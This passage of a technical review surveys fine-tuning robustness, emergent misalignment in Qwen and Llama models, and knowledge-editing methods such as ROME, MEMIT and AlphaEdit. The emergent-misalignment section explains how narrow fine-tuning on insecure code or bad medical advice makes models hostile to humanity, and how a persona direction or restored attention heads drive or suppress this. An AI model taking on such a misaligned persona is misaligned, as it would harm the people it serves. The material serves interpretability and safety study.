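score after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(score before) - ||Δθ|| / σ)

Both scores are averages over random noise of size σ in each weight, ||Δθ|| is the total length of the fine-tuning change, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper uses a score of 0.9 and a σ of 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B. With those values, a weight change of length 0.003 lowers the guaranteed score to 0.61. The noise across all seven billion weights has a length of about 250, so the guarantee covers fine-tuning changes some 80,000 times shorter than the noise the model withstands. This is the same √n gap as before.

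The two kinds of robustness are still related. A small GPT-2 that Chen and colleagues pretrained to tolerate noise forgot less during later fine-tuning than versions trained in other ways. Noise tests may therefore help compare models, but they can't rule out that a particular fine-tune made a small change with a large effect.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-2-7B stayed safe when its weights moved along the line from the unaligned to the aligned weights. Safety fell sharply when they moved in harmful fine-tuning directions, which were almost perpendicular to that line. The danger must lie in a small part of the perpendicular space, because nearly every random direction is also close to perpendicular and random changes do little harm. Training on harmful data easily moves the weights into that part. The paper nevertheless treats the whole perpendicular space as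 dangerous.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) raises a different challenge by reporting that random weight changes often improve large models at particular tasks. Its method rivals standard reinforcement learning by trying many random changes, keeping the best and combining the resulting models' answers by voting. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, matched or beat this method on most reasoning tasks by adding random offsets to a frozen model's logits. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. Whichever explanation is right, the researchers chose the useful perturbations by their scores, so the result doesn't show that unselected noise acts like training.

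### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The examples may be harmful medical advice or code with unmentioned security flaws, and the model may then express hostility to humanity. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that low-rank adapters can produce the effect. Soligo and colleagues, also in 2025, found that separately fine-tuned models have similar directions for it, and that a direction from one model can suppress the behaviour in another.

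The extreme case is a rank-1 adapter, which always writes along the same direction and varies only the strength. If it changes answers on many topics, later layers must be turning that one direction into many different outputs.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the adapter's rank while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, then sampled 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code. The smallest adapter, at rank 1, had the broadest effect, with 10.4 per cent of the answers both coherent and misaligned. The rate fell to 7.4 per cent at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64, and full fine-tuning produced almost no such answers. In the 7B and 14B versions, the rate never exceeded about 2 per cent at any rank, so the result may be specific to the 32B model.

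They suggest that a rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so fine-tuning instead strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already represents, which also makes insecure code more likely. They estimated the persona's direction by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. The shift that fine-tuning caused had a cosine of 0.17 with this direction at rank 1, and -0.10 after full fine-tuning. At rank 1, therefore, only 3 per cent of the shift's squared length lies along the persona direction. This is consistent with a small component having a large effect, but the other 97 per cent could matter too.

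Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the direction causes the behaviour by removing it from the residual stream of a model with more misbehaviour to remove, a full fine-tune on bad medical advice. Removing it in one band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, while removing a random direction left them at about 22 per cent. Removing it at every layer cut them to 3.1 per cent but made the text less coherent. The direction therefore accounts for much of the misalignment in that model, though the test doesn't establish the same for a rank-1 adapter. Adding a persona direction to a different model that had not been fine-tuned this way had a weaker effect. It produced 2.8 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 1.1 per cent for random directions.

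Another experiment supports the argument about gradients. Pushing a 7B model's activations away from the persona direction while training it on the bad medical advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 24 to 50 per cent, whereas random pushes caused no increase. The researchers think training strengthened the persona to compensate for the push. Training could overcompensate in the same way for later layers that oppose a write, and the excess would then appear on prompts where those layers oppose it less.

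### Restoring attention heads

In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, a researcher used cross-model patching to find which parts of a fine-tuned model carry its misbehaviour. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an adapter trained on bad medical advice. The researcher divided it into 1,008 parts (784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices) and tested the effect of replacing activations in some of these parts with the original model's. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

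With those heads restored, a language model acting as judge rated 27 of 36 medical answers safe, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the original. Accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 100 per cent. Restoring the heads found by a similar search in Llama 3.1 8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

According to the write-up, the adapter modifies only MLPs. If so, the 17 heads kept their original weights, and any change in their output came from a change in their input. Most of the harm would then come through unmodified heads, as expected if later layers amplify earlier changes. Consistent with this, the parts that the adapter changed most were not the ones that most affected behaviour (a rank correlation of -0.167). However, the search began by keeping the 200 parts with the largest weight changes, and heads with unchanged weights should have come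 last in that ranking. It would be worth checking the adapter's weights before relying on this interpretation.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran a better-controlled test on three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each, they restored the five heads that moved the residual stream furthest towards misalignment, and compared the result with that of restoring ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

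| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. These adapters modified attention as well as MLPs, so the change in the heads' output combines their responses to changed inputs with the direct effects of the adapters' changes to attention. The answers also came from only nine prompts, with 16 samples each. Still, the comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of those layers would have had the same effect.

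### When a logit score misleads

The August experiment also did the reverse, adding the average difference between the two models' activations to the original model. The logit margin between a safe and an unsafe answer to multiple-choice questions fell from +25.1 to -0.2, while a random vector of the same length left it at +19.9. By this measure, adding the average difference produced almost all of the harmful behaviour.

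The written answers did not confirm this. Of 15 answers, 14 were safe before the intervention, compared with 9 with the real direction and 12 with the random one. Only two were clearly unsafe with the real direction, and one with the random direction. With so few questions, the gap between 9 and 12 could easily be due to chance. A margin near zero means the two listed options are about equally likely, but the model might not write either of them when it answers freely.

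A per-token score can also understate an effect. Haseeb and Tahir measured the average per-token difference in log-probability between a fixed misaligned answer and an aligned one. Restoring the three shared heads lowered this difference by only 0.06 to 0.12 per token. But a reduction of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over a 200-token answer, which changes the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of nearly 500 million. Evidence for amplification should therefore include the model's written answers as well as its logits, with a random control for both.

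### Amplification or reweighting

In the August experiment, the researcher interpreted the result as override rather than amplification. On this view, the adapter built nothing new and only changed the balance among computations that the original model already had. The safe computation remained, but a stronger one overrode it. That would explain why restoring a few heads repairs the model while adding one direction fails to corrupt it.

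Drake and Eberstadt provide some independent support for this, because they could detect the persona direction in the base model before any instruction training. The failed injection is weaker evidence. If an adapter changes only one layer, adding exactly what it writes at every token to the original model must reproduce the fine-tuned model, because nothing else differs. An average direction doesn't capture how the strength of the adapter's write varies from token to token, so its failure doesn't show that there was nothing to install. Injection has also worked in other cases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports broad misalignment from vectors built in the same way, by subtracting a base model's activations from a fine-tuned model's.

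Both accounts can be true, since a small write may change the balance because existing heads respond to it strongly. To measure how much of the effect comes from those heads, a researcher can add the adapter's exact writes to the original model while holding the heads at their original outputs. If the harmful answers disappear, the adapter acts mainly through the heads' responses, and if they remain, its writes reach the output by another route. This test should work best for low-rank adapters. In the full fine-tune on medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt recovered the misbehaviour only gradually as they kept more of the weight update's directions, so there may be no small set of writes or heads to test.

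## Getting an edited fact through the layers above

How later layers respond to a change is easier to study in knowledge editing than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the editor decides in advance which layers to change and what they should output. A researcher can then compare the intended change with the change measured a few layers higher. The most common methods locate the layers that recall a fact, find a vector that would make the model give the new answer, and calculate the weights that would produce that vector.

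### From a new fact to new weights

These methods change an MLP's second matrix, W. The first matrix turns the stream into a longer vector k, and W multiplies k to produce the MLP's output. The methods treat W as a lookup table in which k is the key for a subject and Wk is the value stored under it. To change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the model, they change W so that the tower's key retrieves a new value.

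Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which edits a single layer:

1. Choose a layer where MLPs matter for recalling facts, and work at the last token of the subject's name.
2. Average the key k over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
3. Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Rome" when the MLP writes it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a".
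4. Calculate the new matrix:

W_new = W + (v - Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the formula disturbs those keys as little as possible. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. Any other key k' receives a fraction of the change:

(kᵀC⁻¹k') / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose this fraction is 0.9 when the Eiffel Tower appears in a different sentence and 0.1 for the Louvre. The edit then mostly carries over to the new sentence, but it also shifts the model's answer about where the Louvre is slightly towards Rome.

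The search for v runs through all the layers above the edit, so v already allows for their reactions on the prompts used. The trouble begins when an editor divides the work between layers, as MEMIT does to store thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, find one target z for the residual stream leaving the last edited layer, L. If h_L is the current stream there, the missing change is z - h_L. Starting from the lowest edited layer, each layer l receives the share

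r_l = (z - h_L) / (L - l + 1)

In Llama-3-8B, where the edited layers are 4 to 8, layer 4 gets a fifth of the missing change. The method then runs the model again and gives layer 5 a quarter of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 gets everything that remains. With the keys for a batch of edits as the columns of K and their shares as the columns of R, the change to each matrix is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

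This is the least-squares solution, which balances the error on the new facts against the disturbance to ordinary keys. A multiplier inside C, typically 15,000, sets how much the ordinary keys count. The original version estimates C from about 44 million tokens per layer, which takes 36 hours for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on one GPU. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, got similar results with less than 0.4 per cent as many tokens.

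AlphaEdit adds stricter protection. It computes a matrix P that removes from a key every direction used by a sample of protected keys. An update multiplied by P writes nothing when it receives a protected key, however large the update is. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the formula as

Δ = R Kᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K Kᵀ P + λI)⁻¹

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits and λ limits the size of the update. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys.

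MEMIT and AlphaEdit both assume that each layer's share of the edit reaches layer L unchanged, with no response from the layers in between.

### What is missing at the last edited layer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, tested this assumption by running AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. They divided the distance to the target after editing by the distance before:

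||z - h_L(after)|| / ||z - h_L(before)|| ≈ 0.33

About a third of the intended change was still missing at layer 8. Dilution can't explain this, because both distances are absolute lengths at the same layer. The figure also counts errors in direction, so an edit that got 80 per cent of the way to the target but strayed sideways by 26 per cent of the full distance would leave the same gap.

Despite the gap, AlphaEdit makes the new answer more probable than the old one for 98.9 per cent of edits on this model, because the search usually pushes the target further than necessary. But no step of the procedure optimised the state that the edited model ends up in, and the gap leaves less margin for changes in wording.

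One cause is incomplete writing. The least-squares formula deliberately gives up part of each edit to protect other knowledge. For a single edit, the formula for MEMIT implies that the layer writes the fraction

q / (1 + q), where q = kᵀC⁻¹k

of its share. This is always less than 1, and it falls when C gives ordinary keys more weight. The corresponding fraction for AlphaEdit is s / (s + λ), where s is the squared length of what remains of the key after the projection. A subject whose key lies mostly in protected directions therefore gets a weaker edit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the fraction at each edited layer, before any later layer could interfere, and found that it stayed near a half.

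The other cause is that the change gets distorted as it passes through the layers. The researchers compared the direction of the change a layer was supposed to make with the direction that arrived at layer 8. As a guide, they plotted a cosine that is multiplied by 0.73 at each layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, had made a similar measurement for MEMIT on the instruction-tuned version of the model.

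| Layers between the write and layer 8 | Guide | Cosine measured for MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

By the guide, the change has turned 43 degrees from its intended direction after one layer, 58 after two and 74 after four. These angles don't measure the size of the change. After four layers the cosine is 0.28, so a change that kept its original length would supply 28 per cent of the intended movement. If the layers in between doubled its length, it would supply 57 per cent, but the movement in unintended directions would double too.

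Liu and colleagues prove that a small share of the edit arrives in exactly its intended direction only if it is an eigenvector of the Jacobian of the layers in between. The procedure does nothing to make that likely, because the target also depends on layers outside that range. A small step still reduces the distance to the target if the cosine between the arriving and intended directions is positive, but the reduction may be slight. With a cosine of 0.34, even a step of the ideal length leaves 94 per cent of that distance.

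The next table shows the remaining distance, as a percentage of the original, while the editor works up through the layers. The first two rows are calculations and the others are measurements by Liu and colleagues, who edited 2,000 facts in one batch.

| | After layer 4 | After 5 | After 6 | After 7 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every share written and delivered in full | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
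| Half of every share written, all of it delivered | 90 | 79 | 66 | 49 | 25 |
| MEMIT | 96 | 91 | 83 | 69 | 36 |
| MEMIT, with each layer asked for the whole remaining change | 119 | 90 | 74 | 56 | 23 |
| MEMIT with replayed targets (FE) | 37 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Ordinary MEMIT falls short of the second row mainly at the lower layers, whose edits have to pass through the most layers. Layer 8 closes about half of the distance that the lower layers leave, as expected if it writes half of its share and nothing interferes afterwards. So incomplete writing could account for much of the final gap, while distortion explains why the lower layers contribute so little.

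Gemma 2 normalises an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so an edit that enlarges the output need not enlarge what the stream receives. On Gemma2-2B, Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one for only 45 per cent of edits, compared with 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B. They suspect the extra normalisation is the cause, but did not test AlphaEdit without it. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, which they tentatively attribute to how that model combines its weight matrices.

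### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the updates. When Liu and colleagues set each layer's update to make the whole remaining change instead of a fraction of it, the final distance fell from 36 to 23 per cent, but layer 4 moved the stream away from the target. If the cosine was still about 0.34, the change that arrived must have been slightly longer than the original gap to have this effect, so the problem was its direction, not a loss of size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied AlphaEdit's finished updates by a constant. Larger updates made edits succeed more often but disturbed more neighbouring facts. The best combined score came from multiplying by 0.9, which made the edits slightly weaker, so closing the gap is not a good goal in itself.

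BLUE finds a separate target for each layer it edits, instead of dividing one target among them. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote each layer's share of a single target directly into the stream, without changing any weights. The last edited layer's share raised the probability of the new answer by nearly 100 percentage points, but the lowest layer's share raised it by less than 10. This difference overstates how much of the edit is lost in the layers above, because the lowest layer's share is also the smallest. But when the researchers searched for a separate target at each layer, every target worked almost perfectly. BLUE therefore edits only the first and last layers of the range, each with its own target. The search for the lower target runs through the layers above it, so it accounts for how they alter the edit.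 Liu and colleagues object that two searches double the computation needed to find targets. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that BLUE takes less time and memory overall, since it updates two layers instead of five.

FE, the method from Liu and colleagues, searches only once, for a target at the lowest edited layer. It then runs the model forward with that target in place and uses the resulting state at each higher edited layer as that layer's target. This adds little computation and keeps the targets consistent with each other, but most of the editing happens in the lower layers. The distance at layer 8 shrinks to 3 per cent.

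Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that layers still write only about half of the change FE specifies. This is compatible with the 3 per cent figure if the target at every layer is the whole remaining correction, because halving the remainder five times leaves 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. FE seems to work by aiming the repeated writes better, not by making any one write more complete.

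DOW-KE does not use an intermediate target. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both calculate an update of the form RB, where B depends on the keys and R holds the shares. DOW-KE keeps B but replaces R with trainable numbers, and trains them at all the edited layers together so that the complete model gives the new answer. Incomplete writing and distortion both affect that answer, so gradient descent can correct for them. The method also keeps updates away from output directions that unrelated knowledge uses. However, it has to adjust more numbers. For 100 edits across five layers of Llama-3-8B, it adjusts about 2 million, compared with 410,000 for one target per edit.

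The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100. The first two columns of results show how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the edited prompts and on paraphrases. The last column shows how often it still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the new one for similar, unedited subjects.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
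|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| FE | 98.4% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9% | 97.3% | 75.2% |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6% | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| DOW-KE | 99.9% | 96.6% | 78.9% |

Liu and colleagues tested FE on a single large batch, where it raised MEMIT's accuracy on paraphrases from 48 to 61 per cent, measured by whether the model wrote the new answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then ran FE themselves on repeated batches, and the advantage did not carry over. On GPT-J, FE's combined score was 80.7, below AlphaEdit's 89.2.

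DOW-KE had the best combined score in five of six comparisons of models and datasets, but they included BLUE only with AlphaEdit, not with MEMIT. By the same measure, the harmonic mean of the three columns, MEMIT with BLUE scores 92.0 and DOW-KE scores 90.8. A variant of DOW-KE with a stricter protection setting reached 99.9, 94.7 and 84.6 per cent, or 92.6 combined. Changing one setting can matter as much as changing the method, and a fair comparison would match the methods' scores on one column before comparing the others. None of these scores measures whether the old fact is still in the model.

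### Choosing which layer to edit

Researchers usually choose which layers to edit by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, and restored one internal state at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6, which is why ROME edits MLPs in the middle layers.

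Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that an edit does not necessarily work best at the layer where the fact is stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and applied ROME to each fact at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of -0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

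The first figure overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation between layers must come from that one. An edit at the last layer comes too late for attention to carry it to the end of the prompt. The result about tracing is more robust. It held for other editing methods, for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the aim was to erase a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in any of these editing tasks.

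Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, including those above it. On this view, many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. ROME fits this explanation because it uses gradient descent to find any write that the upper layers will turn into the new answer, whereas tracing measures what a layer's normal write contributes. BLUE's separate targets also support this explanation, since they worked at every edited layer.

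Self-repair is another possible reason for Hase and colleagues' result. If later components compensate when noise disrupts the subject's name, tracing measures a model that has changed how it recalls the fact, and the state that best restores the answer may not be the one that normally matters most. Hase and colleagues did not test this, and override seems enough to explain what they found. For someone planning an edit, testing it at several layers is more informative than tracing, especially if the tests include paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

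### Failure after many edits

Small disturbances add up when an editing method keeps changing the same matrices. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of the overall size of their weights, rose with every batch. It doubled under AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold under MEMIT, while the matrices in neighbouring layers kept their original norms.

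Larger weights make a layer add longer vectors to the residual stream. Before editing, layer 8's MLP supplied about 1 per cent of the combined length of everything the layers added. This rose to 7 per cent under AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent under MEMIT, where the five edited layers together supplied 85 per cent. This dilutes the contributions of the other layers. New facts may pass through the later layers more easily, but the model loses information it needs for other tasks. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the model preferred the new answer on 49.7 per cent of edited prompts, no better than choosing between the old and new answers at random.

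AlphaEdit's protection lasts longer, but Suresh and Hariharan found stable results only up to about 3,000 edits. By 5,000, all three CounterFact scores for Llama-3-8B had fallen to about 49 per cent. These scores partly recovered by 10,000 edits, and GPT-J's score on edited prompts rose from 48 back to 98 per cent. It is hard to see why 5,000 further edits would restore thousands of earlier ones, so the low scores at 5,000 may partly reflect a fault in the evaluation, a possibility that Suresh and Hariharan leave open. The damage on other tasks is clearer, with Llama-3-8B's MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

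Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues propose two restraints, which they combine in a method called ENCORE. One stops the search for a target as soon as the new answer is the most probable on every prompt used in the search. Without this rule, Llama-3-8B gave facts edited by MEMIT an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in pretraining. The other restraint penalises the size of the weight change, which adds one term to MEMIT's formula:

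Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ + λ_n I)⁻¹

After 10,000 edits, ENCORE scored 88.8 per cent on edited prompts, 78.2 on paraphrases and 60.1 on neighbouring facts, and the model kept its original performance on six other language tasks. The penalty alone raised MEMIT's score on edited prompts from 49.7 to 85.7 per cent. This supports the idea that growing weights cause much of the collapse, although the penalty also limits any other damage an update can do.

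Both restraints weaken individual edits, because stopping early gives a less forceful target and the extra term makes each layer write a smaller fraction of its share. Someone who wants a few edits to hold when prompts are reworded may therefore need a different setting from someone planning thousands of edits. Even with ENCORE, the score on neighbouring facts was far below the unedited model's 89.5 per cent.

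## Checking whether an edit replaced the old fact or overrode it

Editing scores measure whether a model prefers the new answer to the old one, so they don't show whether the edit replaced the old fact or only overrode it. The difference appears only when something weakens the new signal, or when a question makes the model retrieve the old fact in a way the edit doesn't cover.

A tester can look for the old fact by changing the wording or context, asking two-step questions that depend on the fact, restoring activations, or removing part of the edited weights. Paraphrasing is the mildest of these tests because neutral rewording doesn't favour the old answer.

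### Prompts that bring back the old answer

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one after a suitable prefix. The prefixes tested were a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the Wikipedia prefix brought back the old answer in 73 per cent of cases for AlphaEdit, 70 per cent for a related method called PMET, 55 per cent for ROME and 53 per cent for MEMIT. The question prefix did so in 35 to 39 per cent of cases. On the plain prompts, all four methods made the new answer more probable at least 94 per cent of the time.

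These percentages overstate how often a typical edit would fail, because the researchers first tried the prefixes on models edited with ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, and kept only the cases in which an edit had reverted. A model may also repeat a name only because it has just read it. Testers can check for this by running the same prefixes with a third answer that was never true. If, after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, "Madrid" in the prefix produces "Madrid" as often as "Paris" produces "Paris", the test provides no evidence about stored knowledge.

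The same uncertainty applies to Xie and colleagues' findings inside the model. Late attention heads wrote the old answer into the residual stream at the last token. When the researchers zeroed the most prominent of these heads in the ROME-edited Llama model, the old answer's probability fell from 57 to 36 per cent and the new answer's rose from 16 to 21 per cent. These heads clearly contribute to the old answer, but they could be copying it from the prefix instead of recalling it.

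Negating the prompt can also show that an edit takes effect regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), models edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue also continued "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". This suggests that the edit links her name to the word "English" without changing what the model represents about her. The unedited model needs the same test, since it may also handle negation badly.

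### Removing part of the edited weights

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tests for the old fact without mentioning it in the prompt. Its researchers trained a mask, K, the same shape as the edited matrix and made up of ones and zeros. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives the pruned matrix:

W_pruned = W_edited ⊙ K

The mask keeps an edited weight where its entry is one and sets the weight to zero where its entry is zero, so it doesn't restore any original weights.

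For ROME, the researchers trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits, inserting each edit's own matrix in turn. They trained it to make the old answer about 20 times as probable as the new one while keeping the model's outputs close to the original model's, and added a penalty for deleting more than a tenth of the weights. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits in one batch and pruned only the last edited layer.

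The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one. Before pruning, 7 per cent of MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL counted as reversed, compared with less than 2 per cent in every other case.

| Method and model | Weights pruned | Training edits reversed | Held-out edits reversed | Perplexity: original, edited, pruned |
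|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The held-out edits are the most important evidence. The mask wasn't trained on those facts, so it can't contain their old answers, which must come from the remaining weights. The ROME mask also reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama 3.2 when tested on ten kinds of relation absent from its training data.

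However, this measure of reversal is lenient. In Llama 3.2, the old answers had an average probability of only about 0.00002 before editing, and the new ones about 0.0002 afterwards, so a reversal may mean only that one very unlikely word has become more likely than another. A stricter measure is whether the pruned model's top prediction matches the original model's. For held-out ROME edits, the two matched 77 per cent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 72 per cent in Llama 3.2.

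Other ways of pruning had to remove more of the matrix. Zeroing the weights that ROME had changed most also reversed over 90 per cent of edits, but required deleting 30 per cent of the matrix. Deleting whole rows or columns required removing nearly all of it. So arbitrary damage to a tenth of the layer probably wouldn't bring the old facts back, though the study doesn't report the simplest control, a random mask of the same size.

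The missing control matters more for the study's other main result. When the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that edits need the weights that the mask removes. But more than a third of edits succeeded without those weights, and a random mask might also make editing harder. If ROME calculated each update for the full matrix and the mask then deleted part of that update, the layer's output would also have missed its target simply because part of the update was missing.

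### Does over-attention make edits work?

According to the study, edits draw attention away from the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55 to the new answer's logit, compared with its usual 0.13 to the original answer's. Attention in later layers then added far more to the new answer than it normally adds to the old one, while later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed both the initial signal and the extra contribution from attention.

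This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A head can contribute more without attending more if it copies a stronger vector with the same attention weight. And any method that removes the edit's initial signal should also remove its later effects.

Prompts that the edit should not affect give better evidence that attention itself changes. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York and leads the model to give "New York" as the tower's colour. They attribute such errors to "attention drift", in which some heads attend too much to the edited subject. On prompts about the subject's other properties, GPT-J preferred the right answer 80 per cent of the time before editing with ROME and 12 per cent afterwards. When the edited sentence preceded a question about another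 subject, such as the Louvre, the rate fell from 62 to 30 per cent. Scores on the usual test of neighbouring facts, which leaves out the edited subject, hardly changed.

The researchers then replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the original model's. The probability of the wrong, edited answer fell by 54 per cent on one of these tasks and 90 per cent on the other. Attention weights determine which positions a head draws information from but don't contain the answer, so this is a cleaner test than copying a head's output, which could supply the right answer directly.

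Wang and colleagues also found that edits can succeed with less drift. They added a penalty to the search for the new value. It applies to any attention head that attends to the subject more than any head in the same layer of the original model does. With ROME on GPT-J, the penalty raised the score on the subject's other properties from 12 to 28 per cent, and the score when the edited sentence was placed before the prompt from 30 to 49 per cent. The edit's success on its own prompts fell only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, but its score on paraphrases fell from 99.6 to 96.4 per cent.

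At least some of the excess attention is therefore unnecessary for a successful edit. The penalty reduces drift but doesn't forbid it, so a smaller amount could still be essential. Restoring the original attention weights on the edited prompt would test this directly. If "Paris" returned, the edit would depend on the changed attention. If "New York" remained, the heads must be able to carry the new signal while attending normally.

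### Other editing methods

The mask study covers only ROME and MEMIT, but reversal probably extends to other editing methods. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reverse chosen edits made with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SimIE, a method for successive edits. They split the edited matrix into components, take the strongest ones, and train a set of gates to shrink the entries that matter for the chosen facts. Unlike the mask, the gates can be trained without the original model. To approximate its behaviour roughly, they use the edited model with all of the strongest components removed.

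In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, outputs on the edits the researchers wanted to keep still matched the edited model's 74 per cent of the time. Removing all the strongest components reduced this to 21 per cent. Edits are therefore partly separable within the matrix, at least when there aren't too many. None of this shows that the other methods depend on over-attention, since a method could leave the old fact recoverable for a different reason.

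### Why two-step questions return the old fact

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, located the two steps by copying internal vectors into a second prompt that led the model to describe them. On average across many questions of this form in Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the first answer (here Lennon) first appeared at the starting entity ("Imagine") at about layer 8, and the second (Ono) at the last token at about layer 17. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge for the second. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct up to 66 per cent of failures if the best pair of layers was chosen for each question.

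An edit to the fact needed for the second step of a two-step question often doesn't take effect. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing Spain's capital to Hartford. After the edit, the model still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country of which Pablo Picasso was a citizen. GPT-J retrieves this kind of answer at the last token, in MLPs around layers 17 to 21. The edit is in earlier layers and responds to the name "Spain", which the question doesn't contain. *CaKE* (2025) gives a similar explanation. The edit doesn't override the old fact here because nothing in the question triggers it.

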